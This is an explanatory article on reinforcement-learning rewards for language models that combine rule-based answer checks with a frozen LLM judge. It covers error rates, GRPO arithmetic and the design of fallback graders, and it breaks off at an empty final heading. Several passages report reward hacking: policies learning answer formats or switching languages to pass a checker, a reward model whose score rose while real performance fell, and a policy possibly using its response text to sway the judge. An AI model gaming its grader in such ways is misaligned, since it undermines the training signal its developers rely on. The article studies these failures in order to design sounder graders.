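# Combining rule-based checks with a frozen, general-purpose LLM judge in reinforcement learning rewards

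## What are rule-based checks and LLM judges, and how do their verdicts train a model?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader scores it, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, use it after the model has learned to write, to improve skills such as solving mathematics problems. When the problems have known answers, the grader can be a program that compares the model's final answer with a stored one. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program makes mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers written in a form its programmers did not foresee. Some developers therefore add a second grader, another LLM that also judges the answer, and compute the reward from both verdicts.

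### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained. In each round, it writes several responses to a problem, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. The grader gives each response a reward, often 1 or 0. An update then changes the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a well-known run of this kind, which trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step used 16 responses to each of 32 problems, 512 in all, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers rewarded a correct final answer and a prescribed layout, but put no constraint on the reasoning. The grader's verdict on the final answer therefore decides whether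 training encourages the whole response, sound and unsound steps alike.

### What a rule-based check does

A rule-based check is a deterministic program that extracts the final answer from a response and tests whether it matches a reference answer stored with the training problem. To make extraction easy, developers tell the policy to put its final answer in a fixed place, typically a box. The simplest checks compare the two answers as strings. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes better checks, which parse the answer into a structured expression, simplify it, and use symbolic algebra to test whether it equals the reference. Programming problems usually have no reference answer, so the grader runs the submitted program against test cases. *Olmo 3* (2025) extended verifiable rewards to domains beyond mathematics and code.

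It is hard to write a program that can tell whether two answers are equal. A string comparison can treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two matches that more careful programs can also miss: "3 hours" with "180 minutes", and 0.5π with 90° in a geometry problem. Someone could write a rule for each of these, but there is no obvious limit to how many such rules would be needed.

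A false negative is a correct response that the grader rejects, and a false positive is a wrong response that it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that the grader accepts. Suppose the policy writes eight responses, four of them correct, and the grader accepts only two, both correct. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. Both measures are needed to judge a grader, because one that accepts everything has 100% recall while its precision only equals the policy's accuracy.

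Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, put this in a form that connects to training. Write ρ⁺ for the probability that the grader accepts a wrong response, and ρ⁻ for the probability that it rejects a correct one. On average, a correct response then earns more than a wrong one by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

An error-free grader has J = 1. The check in the example has ρ⁺ = 0 and ρ⁻ = 0.5, so J = 0.5, which halves the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect responses. This calculation assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. A check that always rejects a particular notation breaks that assumption, and the policy can learn to avoid the notation.

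### From verdicts to an update

Most of the work on hybrid rewards uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of several responses to the same problem as its yardstick. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, response i gets the advantage

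A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. A positive advantage means that the update makes the response more likely, a negative one that it makes the response less likely, and the size sets how strong the push is. (The full objective also caps how far a single update can move the policy, and penalises it for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself.)

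In the earlier example, two of the eight responses get a reward of 1 and six get 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each of the others has −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. A grader without errors would have given four 1s and four 0s, for advantages of +1 and −1.

| Responses | Reward from the check | Advantage | Reward from an error-free grader | Advantage |
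|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, accepted | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 2 correct, rejected | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 4 wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

Training discourages the two rejected correct responses exactly as much as the wrong ones. It also reinforces the accepted responses more, and discourages the wrong ones less, than it would if the check had accepted every correct response. The policy still learns something useful from this group, but part of what it learns is how to write an answer so that it passes the check.

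With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula depends only on p, the share of the group that the grader accepts. Accepted responses get √((1 − p)/p) and rejected ones get −√(p/(1 − p)), so the rarer an acceptance, the larger its advantage. If all eight responses are wrong and the grader accepts one by mistake, that response gets about +2.65, which is larger in magnitude than any advantage in the table. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives. This matters when adding a more lenient second grader, because a single mistaken acceptance has the most effect on hard problems, where nearly every response is wrong.

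If all rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Tao and colleagues note that this happens whether the rewards are all 0 or all 1. It is often harmless, since the policy has little left to learn from a problem it always solves. But a false negative can also cause it. If only one of eight responses is correct and the check rejects the form in which it is written, all eight rewards are 0 and the policy can't learn from the correct response.

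Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division gives extra weight to problems on which the responses barely vary in correctness, because a small standard deviation inflates the advantages. Some researchers propose leaving the division out. Problems with only a few correct responses among many failures then count for less, although the model may learn the most from them.

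### Language models as graders

A judge is a language model that reads a response, usually together with the reference answer, and returns a verdict or score that serves as the reward. It doesn't need a hand-written rule for converting between hours and minutes, because a competent language model can usually do the conversion. Researchers use "judge", "verifier" and "reward model" loosely for graders that are produced in quite different ways.

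A frozen general-purpose judge is an off-the-shelf model that is prompted to grade responses without being fine-tuned for grading, and its weights stay fixed throughout the run. *DeepSeek-R1* includes one such prompt, used with the general model DeepSeek-V3. The prompt supplies the question, the reference answer and the answer under evaluation, and asks for an analysis followed by a label of correct or incorrect. DeepSeek used these verdicts to select good responses to problems that rules could not grade. The selected responses went into a later round of ordinary fine-tuning, and the verdicts were not used as a reinforcement learning reward. Alibaba's Qwen team did use a judge of this kind in the reward. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an existing chat model, to score responses against a reference answer.

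Other developers train a model specifically to grade answers, called a fine-tuned verifier. Huang and colleagues built one from a general model with 1.5 billion parameters, using rejection fine-tuning. This method samples many outputs from a model, keeps the good ones and trains the model on them. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train their grader on responses from the policy it would later grade. They had it compare several responses with one another. A fine-tuned verifier can be small and need little compute to run, but developers must collect labelled verdicts and train it separately.

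A reward model trained on preferences learns from comparisons. Its training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one not, and training minimises the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Here r is the model's score, x the prompt, y_c the preferred response and y_r the other one, and σ is the function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. The preferences need not come from people. For its helpfulness reward model, *DeepSeek-R1* used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each pair four times, with the order of the two responses shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs on which the difference was clear. The trained reward model gives each response a single score that estimates how well it would do in a comparison, not whether an answer such as "x = 3" is right. The score has no natural threshold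 for "correct".

How a grader was made and what information it receives matter more than its label, because papers use the same terms for different kinds of grader. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) applies the term "reward model" even to its rules. Its "model-based" grader was a fine-tuned model that compared some responses with a known answer and judged others, such as creative writing, without one. Aggarwal and colleagues also call their fine-tuned grader a reward model, although it writes out its reasoning, which a conventional reward model does not do.

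A generative judge writes its reasoning before its verdict, while a discriminative judge outputs the verdict directly. Either kind can be a general-purpose model or a fine-tuned one.

Whether the judge sees the reference answer probably matters more than any of this. A judge that sees it only has to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing, while a judge that doesn't has to work out whether the response is right, which on a hard problem can be nearly as difficult as solving it. A judge without a reference can grade far more kinds of task, including those with no single right answer. But a hybrid reward with a rule-based check already has the reference, and giving it to the judge takes almost no extra effort. Any mistake in the reference can then affect the judge's verdict as well as the check's.

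### Why developers started with rules

Until about 2024, the reward for training a language model usually came from a reward model trained on human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR for a simpler method that keeps the same training objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise. A month later, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* described using rules wherever possible, on the grounds that they resist manipulation. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) popularized the combination of rule-based rewards and GRPO, which, according to Gupta and Joshi, now underlies most open reasoning models.

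DeepSeek's researchers said they kept neural reward models out of the reasoning tasks because retraining such models takes a lot of computing and complicates the pipeline, and because they had seen reward hacking in large-scale training. Reward hacking means that the policy earns more reward without doing the intended task better. It happens when the policy produces outputs that the grader overrates, and training then makes those outputs more common.

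The evidence for this does not extend to all model-based grading. The researchers documented a case involving their helpfulness reward model, which learned from preferences and saw no reference answer. Training against it raised the reward while performance on programming contests fell. A frozen judge that compares a final answer with a reference has a much more limited task, and the DeepSeek team trusted one enough to select training data with it. Selecting data demands less of a judge than serving as the reward, however, because the policy does not adapt to the judge's mistakes over thousands of steps.

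The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (May 2025) describes a training stage that used rules, a prompted judge with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on preference data. According to the report, well-designed rules are highly precise and prevent reward hacking, while the judge avoids the false negatives that rules alone can produce. The stage covered more than 20 kinds of task, each with its own scoring criteria. A hybrid reward in the stricter sense applies both a rule-based check and a judge to the same task, for instance by calling the judge only when the check rejects an answer.

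## How many correct answers do rule-based checks reject?

Common rule-based checks reject between 5% and 22% of correct answers on widely used mathematics datasets, and between 42% and 65% on general science questions. The rejection rate depends on the problems, the checking program and its configuration, and the model that writes the answers. The checks rarely accept a wrong answer.

### Where a check goes wrong

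A check normalises an extracted answer before comparing it with the reference. This removes differences that don't affect the meaning, such as extra spaces or different commands for the same fraction in LaTeX, the typesetting code in which models write mathematics. Checks differ most in how they make the comparison. Huang and colleagues tested three popular checks. The one included with verl, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning, mostly compares strings. The other two, from the Qwen team and the company Hugging Face, parse the LaTeX and recognise many expressions that are equal but look different.

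The cases below are typical of the correct answers that such programs reject. They come from Huang and colleagues, Aggarwal and colleagues, and *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which sorts false negatives into 31 subcategories.

| Reference answer | Model's answer | What the program would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| π/4 | 45° | Both are the same angle |
| C(n,4) | n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 | The formula for choosing 4 things out of n |
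| −4ni | −4in | The order of the factors is irrelevant |
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | An interval and an inequality can describe the same range |
| (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | The same pairs in another order | The answer is a set, not an ordered list |
| 16, 3, 1, 1 | w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1 | Which variable each number belongs to |

Converting degrees to radians is simple, but if a model writes just "45", whether it is correct depends on whether the question asked for degrees. Whether order matters also depends on the question. The solutions of an equation can be listed as 1, 2 or 2, 1, but (1, 2) and (2, 1) are different points in the plane. A check that compares the model's answer with the reference answer without using the question cannot tell these cases apart. If it always ignores order, it will accept some wrong answers.

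Xu and colleagues also count 85.71 as correct when the reference answer is 600/7, and 1.3% when the reference is 1.27%. A strict examiner might mark these wrong, so measured error rates depend partly on how lenient the labelling was.

### Measured error rates

Huang and colleagues provide the most useful measurements for ordinary training data. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets that developers use for reinforcement learning, and collected two responses to each problem, 8,000 in all. Some responses came from ordinary chat models and others from models that reason at length. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, labelled each response by comparing its answer with the reference, and its labels agreed closely with human labels. The table shows each check's recall on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the largest of the long-reasoning models. The last column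 comes from a separate test on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset that covers fields such as physics and finance.

| Check | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify (Hugging Face) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.99 on all four mathematics datasets and at least 0.98 on general science, so an answer that one of these checks accepts is nearly always correct. A rejection is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong. Parsing the LaTeX helps a good deal, but even the two checks that do so reject about one in eight correct answers on Skywork-OR1 and around half in general science.

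Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems in the Big-Math dataset. They collected the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but failed Prime Verifier, a widely used check. Two language models, each judging independently, both marked 87,000 of these (38.5%) as correct. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and found that the models had misjudged one.

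The 38.5% is the share of rejected responses that were correct, not the share of correct responses that were rejected, although the paper's abstract is easy to read the second way. There were about a million responses, four for each of 250,000 problems. If most of the others passed and were correct, the 87,000 correct responses that the check rejected are roughly a tenth of all correct responses, consistent with the mathematics columns above. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar figure from another study, in which a check rejected 10.4% of correct answers on the benchmark MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones.

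Rule-based checks reject a far larger share of correct answers on problems chosen because their answers are hard to check. Tao and colleagues graded 750 responses from three models to 250 such problems, assembled by Xu and colleagues. A simple check from verl accepted only 10.1% of the correct responses. Math-Verify's own functions accepted 38.6%, and a version of Math-Verify packaged with verl accepted 68.4%. Precision was between 96.1% and 100%. These recall figures don't represent typical problems, but they suggest that checks will reject a larger share of correct answers as a training set moves towards more complicated ones.

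Many ordinary exam questions have answers that are hard to verify with a rule. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, analysed large collections of Chinese exam questions. Only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the college-level questions from many subjects had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could verify. In their test set, the reference answers to mathematics problems averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on school level, compared with about one word in the benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. These percentages measure how many questions suit a rule-based check, not how often the check is wrong.

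The claim that rule-based checks almost never accept a wrong answer may also be weaker for complicated answers. Aggarwal and colleagues sampled 200 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's model o3 disagreed about such answers, including equations, matrices and piecewise functions. In half of the cases, Math-Verify had accepted the answer and o3 had not. Human annotators agreed on labels for 168 cases, and Math-Verify was right in only 10. The precision and recall reported in the paper imply that 88 of its errors were wrong answers it had accepted. Because the sample contains only disagreements, it can't show how common such errors are, but 88 is too many to treat false positives as errors that only language models make.

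### Why recall falls as the policy improves

Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify had lower recall on responses from stronger models. Its recall averaged 0.92 for the two long-reasoning models, well below its recall for the weaker ones. The mix of correct answers changes because a stronger model solves problems that a weaker one cannot, and according to Huang and colleagues, these are the complex problems that rule-based checks misjudge.

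For example, suppose a check has 98% recall on a dataset's 80 problems with simple answers and 60% recall on its 20 problems with complicated answers. A weak policy solves 60 of the simple problems and 2 of the complicated ones, so the check's overall recall is about 97%. A strong policy solves 78 simple problems and 15 complicated ones, and recall drops to about 92%. Most of the rejected correct answers now come from the complicated problems, where the policy's success rate rose most.

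The same change can take place within a single training run. In *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues used language models to regrade the responses that two policies produced during GRPO training on 5,000 hard problems. False negatives made up about 20% of responses on average. By the end, 46.7% of the problems had produced at least one for the first policy, and 50.5% for the second. (This count is cumulative, so it could only go up, and its rise does not prove that the check was getting worse.)

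The damage to learning was greatest early on. The check marked every response wrong on 50% of the problems in a batch, but after regrading, only 35% had no correct response. On the 15% that made up the difference, the policy had found a correct answer at least once but could learn nothing from it.

Average recall also doesn't show how unevenly a check's errors are spread across problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found a correlation of 0.53 between a check's failures across eight responses to the same problem, where 0 would mean that failures are independent, although shared difficulty may explain part of this. A check with 94% recall overall can therefore reject nearly every correct response to certain problems.

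The policy can work around some of these errors by changing how it writes. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to box the answer to satisfy Math-Verify, and others that switched to Chinese because the check rejected English. This works when the check's requirements are the same for every problem. It can't help much when the reference answers are inconsistent, such as when one is in radians and the next is in degrees, because the policy has no access to them.

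### Remedies that do not need a judge

Developers can reduce these errors by improving the checking program. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning by construction, so every rejection is an error. Four checker configurations accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were designed to handle. The two lowest rates came from two configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, which disagreed with each other on 49.9% of the rewrites. Changing a setting takes almost no effort, so developers should try that before they add a second model.

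Xin's argument that most of the remaining errors are easy to fix is probably too optimistic as a guide to training. In Math-Verify's default LaTeX configuration, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough for a rejection. But about half of the rewrites tested changed only whitespace or punctuation, which inflates their share of the failures. The same configuration rejected rewritten sets about as often (37.5%, against 37.2% for whitespace and punctuation), but the test contained few of them. Xin acknowledges that real responses do not contain these variants at equal rates. In responses written by a model, Xu and colleagues found that the leading cause was natural language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation. There is no fix for matching "any odd number of participants" with "odd" that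 is as easy as writing a rule for stray punctuation.

More lenient rules can also accept wrong answers. One of Xin's configurations tries an exact text match, then compares the answers as numbers with a tolerance of 0.01%, then uses symbolic algebra. It accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000, and it accepted every other off-by-one answer of that size or larger that it could judge. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a cruder check that used the first number in the response and accepted 100 of 120 wrong mathematics responses. Requiring an explicit marker before the final answer cut this to 28, and stricter handling of numbers cut it to zero. The experiment counted only false positives, but a check that requires a marker will reject any correct response that omits it.

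Developers can also restrict the form of the answer. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task checkable by a program wherever possible, since a program returns the same score every time, instantly and almost for free. Sometimes an instruction such as "answer in radians" is enough. Rewriting the problems to have numerical or multiple-choice answers is a bigger change, and it affects what the policy learns.

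Aggarwal and colleagues measured this by training the same 4-billion-parameter model on three sets of problems about the same topics, with complicated mathematical, numerical or multiple-choice answers. On a benchmark that requires complicated mathematical answers, the model scored 29.7% after training on complicated answers, 27.3% after numerical ones and 25.0% after multiple choice. Averaged over all their benchmarks, training on numerical answers did almost as well as training on complicated ones (31.2% against 31.8%), but training on multiple choice reached only 25.2%. One likely reason is that a model can work backwards from the options instead of deriving the answer. When the researchers removed the options from an existing test, o3's score fell from 69.1% to 62.9%. Numerical answers therefore look like a reasonable compromise where the subject allows them, but multiple choice does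 not.

The last option is to drop the problems that a check handles badly. This would discard about 40% of the mathematics questions in Su and colleagues' exam data and more than half of the questions in other subjects. To test the effect on training, Xu and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems with easily checked answers and another on 5,000 problems known to cause false negatives, using the same rule-based check for both. On a test of hard-to-check problems, the first copy scored 53.0% and the second 58.6%. On MATH, they scored 72.6% and 72.4%. The datasets differ in other ways, so checkability may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that keeping hard-to-check problems can be better than removing them, even when the check often rejects correct answers.

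### When a check is enough

Huang and colleagues advise using a rule-based check alone where its precision and recall are both high, though they don't say how high. Whole numbers and multiple-choice letters usually qualify, because they can be written in few ways. Answers in the AIME competition, for example, are all whole numbers from 0 to 999.

Training results from Aggarwal and colleagues support the distinction between simple and complicated answers. On DeepScaleR, where many answers are numerical, a model trained with Math-Verify averaged 28.7% across their benchmarks, compared with 30.5% for one trained with a large language model as the only grader. On a dataset with only complicated mathematical answers, the averages were 16.3% with Math-Verify and 31.8% with the language model. Before training, developers can read a sample of the policy's rejected responses to see which case is closer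 to their own. They should do this again later in the run, because a check that worked well enough for the initial policy may reject many more correct answers from a stronger one.

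## How does a judge act as a second opinion on rejected answers?

A rule-based check is nearly always right when it accepts an answer, but often wrong when it rejects one. The simplest hybrid reward therefore keeps the check's acceptances and sends its rejections to a judge. This fallback design recovers some of the correct answers that the check misses, but the judge also accepts some wrong ones. Because most of the answers it receives are wrong, even a low error rate can let many of them through.

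### The procedure

The grader handles each response in five steps:

1. Extract the final answer. If there is none, the reward is 0.
2. Compare the answer with the reference answer, using the rule-based check. If they match, the reward is 1 and the procedure ends.
3. Otherwise, put the reference answer and the extracted answer into a prompt and send it to the judge.
4. Find the verdict in the judge's reply, where it has to take a fixed form.
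5. Convert the verdict into a reward, 1 if the answers are equivalent and 0 if they are not.

Huang and colleagues used Math-Verify as the rule-based check and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general-purpose reasoning model, as the judge. They prompted the judge to reply with a boxed 1 if the answers are mathematically equivalent, and a boxed 0 if they are not or if the extracted answer is nonsense, such as a random string.

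If c is the check's verdict and j the judge's, each either 0 or 1, then

reward = max(c, j)

Running both graders on every response would give the same rewards but require more calls to the judge. The judge can only change a reward from 0 to 1, so it can't correct the check's false positives, such as the ones Aggarwal and colleagues found among complicated answers. It also can't help when the extraction fails, because a response with no answer in the expected place never reaches it.

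The judge replies in text, which a program has to turn into a number. NVIDIA's *LLM as Judge*, a tutorial for the company's training library NeMo Gym, shows typical code that searches the reply for two fixed labels and sets the reward by whichever appears first. This can give the wrong reward if the judge reasons before it decides, since it may mention a label that it later rejects. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, instead ask for the verdict on the last line, as the single word CORRECT or INCORRECT. With these labels, a program that only searched for "CORRECT" would accept every answer, because the word also occurs inside "INCORRECT".

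A call to the judge can also fail, for example by timing out. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.judge* documentation, the library treats a failed call as a separate outcome and leaves it out of the results, but counts a reply without a readable verdict as a wrong answer. If the code gave every failed call a reward of 0, training would include false negatives caused by the failed calls rather than by the answers.

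### What the judge should see

The judge needs the reference answer and the extracted answer. Developers disagree about whether it should also see the question and the rest of the response.

Huang and colleagues withheld the question from judges that had no training in grading, to reduce overthinking. They don't explain why this would help, but a small model that sees a mathematics problem may well start solving it, then grade the answer against its own faulty solution. Without the question, it can only compare two expressions, which is often enough. In one of their examples, the reference was π/4 and the policy answered 45°. The judge converted one into the other and accepted the answer.

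But whether two answers match sometimes depends on the question. For example, the question may determine whether the order of two numbers matters or whether a bare "45" is in degrees. A judge that doesn't see the question has to guess in these cases, much like the rule-based check.

It is unclear how much withholding the question helped. Huang and colleagues gave the question to their fine-tuned verifiers but not to the general-purpose judges, so differences between the two groups could come from fine-tuning, the prompt, or both.

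Another way to prevent overthinking is to give the judge the question but tell it not to solve it. Huang and colleagues did this when they used GPT-4o to label their test data. Zhang and colleagues did it for BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, with a prompt that also forbids the judge from arguing for any answer other than the reference. This probably works better with a large judge, which is more likely to follow the instruction.

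Zhang and colleagues give their fallback judge the question, the reference, the extracted answer and the policy's full response, which they cut to 8,000 characters for mathematics. The full response can clarify what a variable stands for or which unit the answer is in. However, the policy may learn to use the additional text to influence the verdict.

The prompt also has to specify how lenient the judge should be. In search tasks, Zhang and colleagues tell the judge to accept abbreviations, aliases and answers at "a different but correct level of specificity". Their examples, such as "USA" for "United States", are harmless, but a judge could also accept "France" for "Paris" under the same instruction. The standard of correctness therefore depends partly on how the judge interprets such phrases, whereas a rule-based check's standard is set in its code.

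### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose the policy writes 1,000 responses, 600 of them correct. The rule-based check has a recall of 0.86, the average Huang and colleagues report for such checks, and accepts no wrong answers. It accepts 516 responses and rejects 484, of which 84 are correct and 400 are wrong.

Now suppose the judge recovers half of the 84 correct answers and accepts 5% of the 400 wrong ones. It adds 42 correct responses and 20 wrong ones. The hybrid reward then accepts 578 responses, 558 of them correct. Recall rises from 0.86 to 0.93, and precision falls from 1 to about 0.965.

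Only 42 of the judge's own 62 acceptances, or 68%, are right, which makes them much less reliable than the total suggests. The judge accepts only 5% of the wrong answers it reads, but it reads almost five wrong answers for every correct one because the rule-based check has already accepted most of the correct answers, including all the easy ones.

The mix depends on how good the policy is. The table shows results for the same check and judge on policies that get 200, 600 and 900 responses right. Recall is 0.93 in every row.

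| Correct responses out of 1,000 | Correct answers the judge adds | Wrong answers the judge adds | Share of the judge's acceptances that are right | Precision of the hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 | 40 | 26% | 0.82 |
| 600 | 42 | 20 | 68% | 0.97 |
| 900 | 63 | 5 | 93% | 0.99 |

Among the weak policy's rejected answers, the judge accepts nearly three wrong ones for every correct one. A hybrid reward is therefore least precise on hard problems and early in training, when most responses are wrong. A grader's precision on a strong model's responses is a poor guide to how it will perform on a weak model's.

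The quantity J from Gupta and Joshi's survey, the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong response, does not depend on this mix. Let R be the check's recall, q the share of missed correct answers that the judge recovers, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the check itself accepts no wrong answers, J equals R for the check alone. For the hybrid reward,

J = R + (1 − R)q − f

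In the example, this is 0.86 + 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.88. The judge halves the number of false negatives but raises J by only 0.02. Adding a judge increases J only if (1 − R)q is greater than f.

This condition gives a rough test of whether a judge is accurate enough for a given dataset. On MATH, where Math-Verify has a recall of 0.95, a judge that recovers half of the missed answers must accept fewer than 2.5% of the wrong ones. In general science, where the same check has a recall of 0.47, it can accept up to about 26% and still increase J. So a mediocre judge may help a lot on science questions and do harm on ordinary mathematics problems. (The formula treats the judge's errors as random. If the policy learns to produce the answers that the judge wrongly accepts, f grows during training.)

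### Sending fewer wrong answers to the judge

A developer can get fewer false positives from the same judge by not sending it obviously wrong answers. The grader then calls the judge only when the rules can't decide, instead of on every rejection.

*SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026) describes a reward of this kind for an agent that answers questions by searching the web. The rules test for an exact match, equal numbers or equal sets, and return 1 or "inconclusive". They are typically inconclusive for paraphrases, different names for the same entity, and answers in another language. When the rules are inconclusive, the judge reads the question, the answer and the reference, and returns a score between 0 and 1.

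In the team's formula, however, the rules have no way to reject an answer. Any answer they don't accept is inconclusive and goes to the judge, which amounts to calling the judge on every rejection. Avoiding any of these calls would require a third outcome for answers that are definitely wrong, such as 15 when the reference is 12.

In the example with 1,000 responses, if rules could reject 300 of the 400 wrong answers without rejecting any correct ones, the judge would read 184 answers instead of 484. If it still accepted 5% of the wrong answers it read, it would add 42 correct answers and only 5 wrong ones, raising the hybrid reward's precision from 0.965 to 0.99. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the rules would catch simple errors, such as 15 in place of 12, which the judge is less likely to accept than complicated wrong answers. If all 20 wrong answers that the judge accepts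 without the extra rules were among the 100 that remain, the rules would save computing but leave precision unchanged.

A rule for definite rejections can also easily reject correct answers. For example, 3 and 180 are equivalent if the first is in hours, the second is in minutes, and the extraction has dropped the units. The same problem arises with 0.5 and 50%. Such a rule is safest when the question fixes the unit and the format.

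In mathematics, Zhang and colleagues decide whether to use the judge for each problem, rather than for each answer. They call it only if the reference answer is a free-form description that no program could match, and use symbolic comparison alone for all other problems. Developers can sort the problems before training, and the judge never sees a wrong answer to a problem with a numerical reference. But if the symbolic check wrongly rejects an equation or a set, the grader can't recover the correct answer. For search questions, where the check is an exact match, they call the judge on every mismatch, as long as the response contains an extracted answer. This seems reasonable, since an exact match rejects any name spelled differently from the reference.

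### What the measurements show

Huang and colleagues tested judges as they would be used in a fallback design. They took responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, removed every answer that Math-Verify had accepted, and scored the judges on the rest. Random guessing had an average precision of 0.17 across the four mathematics datasets. A random guesser's precision is about equal to the share of correct answers in the pool, so roughly one rejected answer in six was correct, about the same as in the example above (84 out of 484).

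The small judge later used in training had an average precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.49. Since one answer in six was correct, it accepted about 5% of the wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a larger general-purpose model, had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.51, so it accepted about 2% of them. The best fine-tuned verifier, general-verifier, had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86, but it was also given the question, which was an advantage.

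Each dataset contributed 2,000 responses from four models, and the check missed between 5% and 12% of the correct ones. If the models contributed equally, the recall figures for each dataset come from a few dozen correct answers at most, so small differences between judges mean little.

The general-purpose judges did worst on Skywork-OR1, the dataset on which Math-Verify missed the most correct answers. All six had their lowest recall there, and five had their lowest precision. The small judge recovered only 33% of the missed answers, and about half of the answers it accepted were wrong. This is unsurprising, because when equivalence between two answers is hard to check with a program, it is often hard for a small model to work out too.

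Huang and colleagues also compared the check, the judges and the combinations on all responses from the same model, including those the check accepts. Each cell gives precision, then recall, as percentages.

| Grader | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 99.9 / 95.1 | 99.5 / 93.5 | 99.7 / 95.3 | 98.8 / 87.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B alone | 99.1 / 78.0 | 97.9 / 77.4 | 98.2 / 76.9 | 94.8 / 72.1 |
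| Both, as a fallback design | 99.2 / 97.6 | 98.6 / 96.8 | 98.9 / 97.9 | 95.4 / 90.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 99.7 / 95.4 | 99.3 / 93.8 | 99.7 / 93.0 | 97.9 / 88.0 |
| Math-Verify, then Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8 / 97.2 | 99.3 / 97.4 | 99.7 / 98.2 | 97.1 / 90.4 |

On its own, the small judge grades worse than the check on every dataset. It rejects more than a fifth of the correct answers, which Huang and colleagues explain by saying that small models can overthink straightforward cases. But adding it to the check still raises recall by about three percentage points, because the two make different mistakes. The check accepts the straightforward answers even if the judge would reject them, and the judge recovers some of the answers that need a conversion or a calculation. The larger judge's recall is about the same as the check's or lower, but together they miss far fewer correct answers than either does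 alone.

Huang and colleagues report that the hybrid grader's precision stayed above 98% for most combinations on the first three datasets. On Skywork-OR1, precision with a general-purpose judge was between 95% and 98%. With the small judge, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 1.2% to 4.6%.

Precision in training may well be lower than in this test. The responses came from a strong reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, whereas the policy that Huang and colleagues went on to train was a 7-billion-parameter base model, which gets far more problems wrong at the start. (The hybrid reward with the small judge still produced a better policy than the check alone.)

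### How the second opinion changes the update

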